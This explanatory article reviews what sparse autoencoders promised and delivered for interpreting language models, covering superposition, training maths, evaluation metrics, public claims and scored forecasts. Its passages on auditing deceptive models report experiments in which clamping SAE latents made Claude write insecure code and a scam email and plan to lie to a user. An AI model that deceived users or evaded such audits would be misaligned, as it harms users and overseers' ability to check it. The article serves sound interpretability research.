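# What sparse autoencoders were expected to deliver in 2023–2024, and what they delivered by 2026

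## What sparse autoencoders do and why they raised hopes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a few active parts drawn from a very large set, and researchers hope that a person can name each part. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Two papers from September and October 2023 made SAEs a popular way to study language models. Some researchers came to hope that SAEs would let them list the concepts in even the largest models and check those models for dangerous behaviour.

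Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a language model's individual neurons are mostly hard to interpret. At each layer, the model turns the text it is processing into a list of numbers, called the activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When this one fires, an observer cannot tell which of the four is present, and switching it off disrupts the model's handling of all four.

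### Superposition

The SAE work grew out of one explanation for this, the hypothesis of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property or concept, such as "this text is in Korean". A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that later layers can still read the features easily as long as few are active at once.

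Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in tiny networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Given five features, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time, but represented more than two when they were rarely active.

An example with five features in a plane shows why rarity matters. Their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the points of a pentagon. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readout is about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, their own readouts fall to 0.19, while the readout for the inactive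 feature between them is 0.62. The same filter then removes both active features and leaves only the inactive one. Such errors matter little if the two features are hardly ever active together.

This account would explain the four-topic neuron. Citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean seldom appear in the same passage, so their directions can overlap with little interference. The neuron responds to all four because each direction has a positive component along the neuron's axis.

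Real models may not work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features, also doesn't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it produces a neuron that fires for two features, even though the network has no superposition. The team also trained networks whose neurons typically fired one at a time, and those neurons were still polysemantic.

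Whether models use superposition remains unsettled, and Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's hypotheses. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats SAE results as direct evidence for superposition, because researchers extracted millions of readable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose activations have far fewer dimensions than that. But researchers choose how many directions a dictionary has, so a large dictionary doesn't by itself show that the model uses that many. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that some of the odd patterns in SAE dictionaries appear even without superposition, when the underlying features are at right angles to each other.

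### From activations to latents

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, one might hope to work backwards from many activations to the directions. An SAE attempts this by writing each activation x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly direction i is present. One such unit, with its direction, is a latent, and the full set is the dictionary. (Both 2023 papers call latents "features", which blurs the question of whether a latent matches anything the model uses.)

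The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes all the latents in one pass:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Wₑ is a table of learned weights, bₑ a list of learned offsets, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, adds the directions back up to give a rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over a large sample of activations,

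L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the latents, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The formula contains no labels specifying which concepts the latents should represent.

A small case shows the trade at work. Take a dictionary of three directions in two dimensions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0, and the activation x = (2.2, 1.6). Here are four ways to describe it, with λ = 0.1:

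| Latents (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.300 |
| (2.2, 1.6, 0) | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 3.8 | 0.380 |
| (0, 0, 2.6) | (1.56, 2.08) | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.900 |
| (0.97, 0, 1.97) | (2.15, 1.58) | 0.003 | 2.94 | 0.297 |

The first two rows both rebuild x perfectly with two active latents, but the first has a smaller penalty. Using d₃ alone is sparser but leaves too much error at this λ; above λ = 1.6 it would have a lower loss than the first row. The last row has the lowest loss. It uses the same latents as the first row but with slightly smaller values, because the penalty also pushes latents below their proper size. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this shrinkage among the penalty's known side effects.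 Several later designs choose the active latents in other ways, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the largest.

The encoder is also limited because it cannot separate every mixture of features in a single pass. In this example, it can compute f₁ as 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1 and f₃ as 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, which matches the first row exactly. But when the same encoder receives the activation (0, 1), which is direction d₂ alone, it gives f₃ a value of 1.25 instead of zero. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms but chose the weaker one because it can handle very large datasets, and because they worried that a stronger method might recover structure that the model itself cannot access.

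### The experiments of 2023

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". It was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of the layer that holds the neurons). They recorded 8 billion activations and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, but mostly analyzed one with 4,096. They set aside 168 of its latents, which never fired on 100 million test examples, and another 292 that fired less than once in a million.

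One latent responded to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron matched Arabic script nearly as well; the most similar one fired for a mixture of non-English languages. Subtracting the latent from the activation made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is stronger evidence than the match with the text, because SAE training doesn't use information about what the model does with an activation afterwards. The researchers acknowledge cherry-picking this latent and the few others they studied closely, since a script or a DNA sequence is easy to check by computer.

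To assess typical latents, co-author Adam Jermyn scored latents and neurons on a scale of 0 to 14 without knowing which was which. The sample included weak as well as strong activations, because many neurons seem interpretable only at their strongest activations. Across 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron represented. The gap is large, but the scores came from a single rater who had helped write the scoring rules.

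The automated ratings cover far more latents. Anthropic's model Claude read examples of text on which a latent fired, wrote a short description, and used it to predict the latent's activity on new text. Latents scored higher than neurons on this test too. In a second test, Claude used the description to identify which next tokens the latent made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

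In a control experiment in the appendix, however, the team shuffled the language model's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. On the activity-prediction test, the shuffled model's latents got a higher median score than the original model's. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which made them easy to describe and gave them excellent scores. On the other two tests, the original model did better. The shuffled model's results fell to chance on the next-token test, and human raters favoured the original model's latents. So the 2023 evidence that latents reflect something the model learned comes mainly from their effects on its output and from human judgement, and rather little from the automated score that others later used most widely.

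Two more findings added to the optimism. The team trained a second model from a different random start and looked in its dictionary for the nearest match to each latent. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the latents are more than accidents of one training run. Bigger dictionaries also gave finer distinctions. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, and one of these responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which nobody had thought to look for. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the basic result on another one-layer model and found a significant fraction of latents interpretable, but more than half fell into a cluster that almost never fired and that Nanda could not interpret.

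The parallel paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came out a few weeks earlier and used essentially the same loss on two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Both models have several layers, and the team worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total that passes from one layer to the next. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The team compared the automated readability scores of its latents with those of random directions and of directions found by two classical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

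In the early layers, the SAE's latents were clearly more readable than the alternatives. By layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the final layer they showed minimal improvement over the alternatives. The latents were still not very readable, and the first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match between description and behaviour. In MLP layers, so many latents died that there were sometimes fewer live latents than neurons. The SAE did better in a more practical test, in which the team edited activations to change which name the model supplied in sentences like "Alice gave a snack to". This took fewer edits with SAE latents than with PCA components.

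The work drew attention well beyond the field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, described a latent for "God" that raised the odds of "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" as the next token. In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped the work would lead to a way to monitor and steer models from the inside.

### How researchers score a dictionary

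Four measures recur throughout the literature.

L0 is the number of latents that are active, meaning above zero, for a typical activation. A person can read through twenty active latents but could hardly read through two thousand.

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. It is 100% when the reconstruction error is zero.

Loss recovered tests the reconstruction inside the model. Researchers replace the real activation with the rebuilt one, let the model carry on, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

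(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* the loss with the rebuilt activation, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. If those are 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0, the score is 0.8. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with their main dictionary and 94.5% with a 131,072-latent one. They warn that such percentages flatter the SAE, since a model with a layer zeroed out is an especially bad point of comparison. Cunningham and colleagues reported the damage directly: with rebuilt activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity (roughly, how many next tokens the model is hesitating between) rose from 25 to 40.

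Readability scores are the human and automated ratings already described.

A dictionary can score well on all four metrics and still not help someone detect a harmful request or find out why a model lied. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could give every activation its own latent, achieving an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction without teaching us anything. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but had "yet to find anything satisfactory", so they relied on a mixture of inspection, firing rates, reconstruction and toy problems.

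Later attempts have not closed that gap. Karvonen and colleagues assembled a suite of eight tests, ran it on more than 200 SAEs, and found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably translate into better practical performance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's scores and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE received more training.

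### Probes, steering and baselines

Judging whether SAEs are useful requires a downstream task, meaning a practical job such as flagging harmful requests, and another method to compare them with. For detection, the usual comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property off the activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Probes need little compute and predate SAEs by years, but a probe finds only the property that someone thought to label. Much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find properties no one would have thought to label, such as base64 that encodes ordinary text.

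Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. With an SAE, the researcher chooses how much to raise or lower a latent, then adds that multiple of the latent's direction to the original activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of reconstruction error. Researchers can also steer without an SAE by averaging the activations over texts that have some property, subtracting the average over texts that lack it, and using the difference as the direction.

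These older methods serve as baselines, the simpler or established methods that a new tool has to beat on a task before anyone has a practical reason to switch. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a fair test compares a classifier built on SAE latents with a probe trained on the original activations, with the same information available to both. Neither of the 2023 papers ran that comparison. They compared SAEs with neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA, all of which, like SAEs, work without labels.

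## What was publicly claimed, and how firmly

The 2023 papers showed that people could interpret SAE latents more easily than neurons, but not that the latents were useful for practical tasks. Expectations about usefulness therefore rested on argument, and public claims varied widely in firmness. Some people expressed hopes, and some made conditional claims of the form "if we could do this, we might be able to do that". A few made forecasts, and a few stated as fact that the field had already achieved something. Scoring has to account for these differences, because a researcher who called a plan speculative was not wrong if the plan failed.

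### The hope for a complete list

The most ambitious expectation is older than the SAE papers. In "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Elhage and colleagues discussed what researchers would gain if they could "solve" superposition. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never, for example, deliberately deceive its users. Testing gives only limited grounds, because it covers only the inputs that testers try. The team proposed to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. Researchers could then begin to make statements about the whole model, such as that it contains no circuit (a set of connected features that together carry out a computation) of a certain dangerous kind. They might also catch "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

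For this purpose, the list has to be complete or very nearly complete, because the feature that matters may be missing even from a list of 99% of a model's features.

Elhage and colleagues made these claims conditionally. They wrote that enumerating features "would be a powerful primitive" for claims about behaviour, but that every route to it looked very difficult in modern language models. One route was to find the feature directions after training, which is what SAEs attempt. The team pointed out that researchers would not know how many features to look for. Researchers might also have to search a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens for a thousand times as many directions as there are neurons, which the team called "a major engineering challenge".

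Chris Olah, the head of Anthropic's interpretability team, returned to the idea in May 2023 in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note about long-term goals. Olah (2023) wrote that "having a complete set of features might give one a hook to enumerate over", but he called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and gave the plan "a significant chance of not working".

A complete list of features might also be too long for anyone to read, a problem Olah called scalability that the plan would have to solve. Olah hoped that features would come in families. For example, some neurons each respond to a particular word fragment in a particular language, and someone who understands that pattern doesn't need to study every case. If features didn't come in families, AI systems might have to read the list instead. Olah thought there was a significant chance that this would be very important, but also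 worried about trusting one AI system to audit another's safety.

### "Engineering rather than science"

In October 2023 Anthropic made its firmest statement about SAEs that year. Announcing its results on the one-layer model, the company wrote that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". It qualified this with "we feel", and the word "next" allows for other obstacles later. The statement is a judgement about the present, but it implies that more computing power and better software should carry the method from tiny models to frontier models, the most capable of their day.

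The evidence for this was thin. Anthropic had tested only one-layer models, and in the deeper models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the latents' advantage in readability had nearly disappeared by the final layer. Anthropic was also much less definite about uses than about obstacles. It hoped to monitor and steer models "eventually" but gave no date.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet paper

Eight months later the team had results from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) listed this as its first key result: "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." This is an assertion of fact, and a fairly narrow one, because a model can have many interpretable features and still be mostly opaque.

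The team also reported latents that seemed relevant to safety, including ones for security holes in code, deception, power-seeking, flattery, bias and biological weapons. To test whether these affect behaviour, the researchers clamped them, holding each one at a chosen multiple of its highest observed value. Clamping the latent for unsafe code at five times its maximum led the model to write a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security bug. The model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do, when the latent for scam emails was clamped at ten times its maximum, and it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user when a secrecy latent was clamped at five times its maximum.

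One case study illustrates the audits they had in mind. The researchers told Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though a language model can't do that. Among the latents active just before the reply, the team noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they might not have predicted the conflict latent in advance, which they saw as a reason to prefer a method that needs no labels. But they had picked a prompt that reliably produced a false answer, so they knew there was a falsehood to explain, and an auditor usually doesn't know that.

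"Scaling Monosemanticity" stated that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. It warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that a model trained on countless stories of betrayal will naturally have some representation of betrayal. The long-run hopes were to know reliably whether a model is deceiving people, and to detect when a model is helping with biological weapons and stop it. The paper left questions for later work, such as which latents become active during jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and whether SAEs could detect that further training had made bad behaviour more likely.

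A related hope was that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use. This would require SAEs to work on material unlike anything in their training data. The team had some encouraging evidence that they could, since the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the team had trained the SAEs only on activations from text. They called this and similar observations very preliminary.

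In the paper, Templeton and colleagues were most cautious about finding a complete list of features. They did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, even in the single layer they studied, and thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". They had no estimate of the total and no way to tell when a list was complete, "if that's even the right frame". Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued later that year that it might not be. Getting every feature in every layer with their methods would have taken much more computing power than Anthropic had used to train the model.

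Templeton and colleagues reported problems that are hard to reconcile with "engineering rather than science", because cheaper training would not solve them. They called some of their limitations superficial, but described others as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address". They could measure how well an SAE balanced reconstruction against sparsity, but not whether that balance captured what they cared about. They also suspected that many features are spread over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer therefore cannot properly recover them. They found the theory of features and superposition useful, but wrote that it "still isn't that tested".

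### In the press

Anthropic and its staff made bolder claims to journalists about what the field had achieved. The company described the work as "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model", according to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). Olah told the New York Times that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", after acknowledging that many other challenges lay ahead. He told TIME that a connection between interpretability and AI safety had once "seemed far off", but added, "I think that's no longer true."

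In the same interview, Olah told Perrigo (2024, *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*) that if researchers could really understand these systems, "and this would require a lot of progress", they might be able to tell a safe model from one that only appears safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Perrigo that the experiments suggested the beginnings of something like an X-ray or MRI scan for AI models. Amodei did not set a target date for such an instrument until 2025.

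Newspapers did report the cautions. In the New York Times story, which Deccan Herald ran in India as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, Olah said that interpretability was far from a solved problem. The largest models probably contain billions of features, compared with the roughly 10 million the team had found, and even a complete list would not fully explain how a model works. Perrigo reported the cost of a complete list and the doubts about whether the safety latents would be useful. Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist who had reviewed a summary of the research, called it only a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible.

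Researchers at other laboratories promised less. In a spring 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named two main goals, neither of them a forecast: to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team also expected "to be wrong about at least some of the things in here". In its early steering results, directions built from SAE latents sometimes worked better than existing steering directions, but in other cases the team struggled to improve on them. It found automated descriptions of latents useful, but warned that they might introduce systematic biases.

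In 2024, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had published work on scaling SAEs, said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". He is quoted in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of advanced AI.

### What the sceptics expected

In August 2023, some weeks before the SAE papers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the best-known attack on the field's ambitions, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda had collected twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. Whatever people want to do with interpretability, Segerie wrote, "it is probably better to do it without it". Segerie applied this above all to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it has other aims.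 A month later, Segerie made a firmer claim at the start of a debate with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, saying that "auditing deception with interp is out of reach" (*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*).

Segerie, the sceptic, also hedged, including "probably" in the general rule and opening the post with a warning that it "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong" in order to start a discussion. Both statements are still firm enough to score. Together they amount to a forecast that simpler methods would keep working better and that nobody would catch a deceptive model by looking inside it.

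The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, saying this is the wrong way to reason about new science because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a fair reason not to rule out future uses of SAEs, but it gives no reason to expect the particular uses that were promised.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, had written a long series of posts that judged interpretability as an engineer would, by whether a tool does a practical job better than the available alternatives. Casper published numerical predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper two weeks before that paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out. The paper fell short of Casper's expectations because it offered well-chosen examples. Casper wanted researchers to fix a list of changes to a model's behaviour in advance and test whether SAEs could make those changes as well as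 further training or other editing methods could.

Casper mainly claimed that, as of 2024, nobody at Anthropic had shown SAEs to be competitive, and said what would change this view. Casper also thought it very possible that SAEs would help researchers find useful clues.

Templeton and colleagues had made a small comparison, but it was too limited to answer Casper's complaint. In a few cases, they took the handful of examples that had led them to a latent and computed a steering direction from them without the SAE. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where steering with the latent had worked. The team acknowledged that a direction computed from so few examples is a weak baseline, and left open whether the SAE's advantage would matter in practice.

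### The policy memo and the charge of overselling

The strongest claim of the period came from investors. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a letter to President Biden about AI policy. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It concluded that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm did not name the advancements or hedge the claim, and it later used the same passage in written evidence to the UK Parliament.

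The statement was false. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. According to If Anyone Builds It, Carmack later said that the sentence was "clearly incorrect" and that he "hadn't proofread" the statement. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, also admitted under pressure that it was untrue. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

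On the day the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, Casper wrote that Anthropic and its staff regularly announced groundbreaking progress in interpretability, and that this had consequences outside the field, which seemed to include the memo. Casper had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" (work that makes a company look responsible without making its products safer) explained the research agenda better than safety did.

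Several readers thought this unfair. One pointed out that Olah's "roadblock" remark began with the challenges still ahead, and that the paper included a frank passage on the team's inability to evaluate its results. Another concluded that Andreessen Horowitz had misled governments, not that Anthropic had misled Andreessen Horowitz. A third defended the research, arguing that somebody had to find out whether SAEs work on large models and that independent researchers could not afford the experiment. Casper accepted the points about Anthropic's caution as basically fair, but replied that the public's misconceptions must come from somewhere. Casper thought that researchers should write defensively, and that a headline result such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" is easy to misuse.

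Andreessen Horowitz published its letter half a year before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, so that paper cannot have misled the firm. Anthropic's "engineering rather than science" announcement came a month before the letter and is a likelier influence. But the announcement said an obstacle remained, while the letter called the issue "resolved", and the firm never identified its source.

A narrower complaint, about presentation, is better founded. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes that praises the research overall, one reader worried that names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give "a false sense of security". The name fits the texts that activate the latent most strongly, but most of the time when the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports data that point the same way. The strongest activations were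 essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and tourist attractions. This hardly matters for a bridge, but a reader who sees a latent called "deception" activate could easily conclude that the model is lying.

### Three claims and how to score them

Most of these statements are about one of three claims. The enumeration claim is that SAEs would produce a list of a model's features complete enough that people could check them one by one. The audit claim is that SAEs would help people find, monitor or remove dangerous behaviour. The scaling claim is that SAEs would keep working on the largest models and that the remaining obstacles were engineering problems. The table gives the conditions for each verdict at the end of 2026.

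| Claim | Met | Partly met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Researchers have a list for at least one widely used model, can show that it is nearly complete, and have used it to rule something out | They have such a list for a small model, or for one narrow area of a large model's behaviour | Dictionaries hold many readable latents, but nobody can say how much they leave out |
| Audit | On realistic cases, SAEs do at least one of the three jobs better than the best simpler method with the same information, and more than one group confirms it | SAEs contribute to real audits, but simpler methods do about as well, or nobody has made the comparison | SAEs succeed only in demonstrations that their developers chose, or add nothing to what simpler methods find |
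| Scaling | SAEs work as well on the largest models as on small ones, for a small fraction of the cost of training the model, and the remaining problems yield to more computing power and better software | Researchers can train useful SAEs on the largest models, but important problems remain however much computing power they use | SAEs stop giving readable or useful latents on the largest models, or cost too much to train |

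Elhage and colleagues and Olah presented the enumeration claim as a possibility, and Olah said it might well fail. If it did, a hope would go unfulfilled, but no prediction quoted here would be wrong. Templeton and colleagues said they had no estimate of how many features there are and no way of knowing when a list is complete, so a larger dictionary doesn't count as progress by itself. Better evidence would be a very small reconstruction error, agreement between SAEs trained separately on the same model, and success in finding concepts that the model is known to use.

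The audit claim is also mostly hopes, although Olah went further when he said the connection to safety was no longer far off. A second-best tool can still be useful, and the middle column allows for that, though the demand that SAEs beat simpler methods may seem harsh. The right comparison depends on the task. If the task is to flag a known kind of harmful request, SAEs should be compared with a linear probe. If it is to discover a problem nobody has thought of, a probe has no labels to learn from, so the fair comparison is with an auditor who questions the model at length or searches its training data.

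Anthropic came closest to a forecast on scaling, so being wrong there would count as an error of judgement. The claim could also prove only half right, because a company might train a good SAE on its largest model and still face scientific problems that engineering can't fix. Templeton and colleagues set their own limit on computing power, calling a method untenable if it needs more than the model's own training.

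The same table applies to the sceptics' claims. Segerie's general rule holds up well if SAEs miss the audit claim, or meet it only partly because simpler methods do as well, but it fails if SAEs meet the claim in full. The statement about deception covers every kind of interpretability, so it would be wrong if auditors caught a deceptive model with a linear probe, even though that would not be evidence in favour of SAEs. Casper's complaint that Anthropic had not shown SAEs to be competitive was correct at the time. Whether it remained correct depends on comparisons that other groups began to publish within a year.

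None of the people quoted set the end of 2026 as a deadline, so for the open-ended hopes, "missed" means only that the hoped-for result had not happened by then. Segerie's "out of reach" has no end date either. A lack of successes up to 2026 would support that claim without proving it, while a single clear success would refute it.

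## Forecasts with probabilities attached, and prediction markets

Few people attached probabilities to their expectations of SAEs in 2023 and 2024. Stephen Casper did so twice, in May and October 2024, and a handful of questions on forecasting sites recorded what other people expected. Probabilities are useful because anyone can score them later without first having to judge how confident the forecaster was.

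Nearly all of these forecasts are about the audit claim, particularly whether SAEs would beat simpler methods at practical tasks. No one seems to have put a probability on the enumeration claim. One reader of Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), which scored the May forecasts, thought testing a model for deception by listing its features "probably requires way harder core technology", but gave no probability.

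### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain. Templeton and colleagues published the paper on 21 May, and Casper scored his predictions against it the same day. LoRA, which appears in the table, is a widely used way to train a model further with little compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

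| | Prediction | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the texts that activate latents and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Researchers pick some readable latents and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Training the model further through its SAE latents works better than LoRA | 20% | No |
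| 5 | Running the model with the SAE in place strips out abilities that the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | No |
| 6 | Researchers find and fix by hand a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| 7 | Researchers do the same for a new fault that was not in the training data | 5% | No |
| 8 | The SAE flags unusual inputs without having seen examples of them | 15% | No |
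| 9 | Researchers train the model to withstand hostile changes to its latents | 10% | No |
| 10 | Researchers try arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper expected the top three because other researchers had already done them, while the rest would have been new. He pointed out that none of the three would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques.

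Casper then scored the paper. It earned 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it didn't do, where p is the probability in the table. The total was −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed. The ten probabilities add up to 3.74, which is the number of successes Casper expected on average. The paper had three successes, so its score was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

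This number describes the paper but gives almost no information about the forecaster. Someone who gave all ten predictions a 30% chance, with no idea which were likely, would expect exactly 3 successes and score exactly 0. So would someone who gave the top three no chance and each of the other seven a 3-in-7 chance.

The score of −0.74 is weak evidence even about the paper itself. If the ten outcomes are independent and Casper's probabilities are right, a paper would have three or fewer successes about 43% of the time, so a shortfall this large would be common for a paper that was no worse than Casper expected.

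The sign of the score also depends on one judgement call. Casper ruled that the paper "definitely" didn't count as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because nobody had shown the fix to be competitive. But the prediction's headline mentions only finding and fixing, and comparison with other methods appears in the commentary underneath, as a condition for the result being useful. Templeton and colleagues had turned a false answer into a truthful one by clamping a latent. A generous marker could have accepted that, which would have given the paper four successes and a score of +0.26. When one reader asked whether the paper's steering examples counted as a practical task, Casper replied that they were hand-picked and had no baseline. Both sides agreed about what Anthropic had done and disagreed about what the prediction's wording required.

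### Scoring the forecaster

The usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the ten predictions it is

(0.01² + 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) / 10 = 0.2226 / 10 ≈ 0.022

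That looks superb. The forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

Much of that score comes from easy questions, though. Predicting that a paper about readable latents would include people reading them took no special insight, and it adds only 0.0001 to the sum. A crude rule that gives 90% to anything researchers have already done and 10% to anything they haven't would score 0.01, which is better than Casper's score. Leaving out the three easy predictions raises Casper's score only to 0.026, but the remaining seven are also easy, because most papers don't contain any particular ambitious result named beforehand. Casper's numbers were sensible, but ten predictions about a single paper are too few to distinguish knowledge of SAEs from general knowledge of how research goes. Casper also admitted to having been wrong about interpretability before.

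The judgement call also affects the Brier score. If the harmful-behaviour prediction had been counted as true, the score would have been 0.072, more than three times as high.

### Eight more predictions, with no date

In October 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Casper didn't know enough to distinguish between the companies, so each got the same probabilities. Results from other dictionary-learning methods would also count. Every prediction now required a fair comparison with a suitable baseline, which removed the ambiguity in the May list.

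Casper had become more optimistic. Researchers had started to use SAEs for useful kinds of work, if only on toy problems. Casper was impressed that Marks and colleagues had removed a known gender bias from a small model without labelled data that separated gender from what they wanted to predict. Casper thought interpretability might soon become practically useful, and worried about what would happen if companies used it to make their models more capable.

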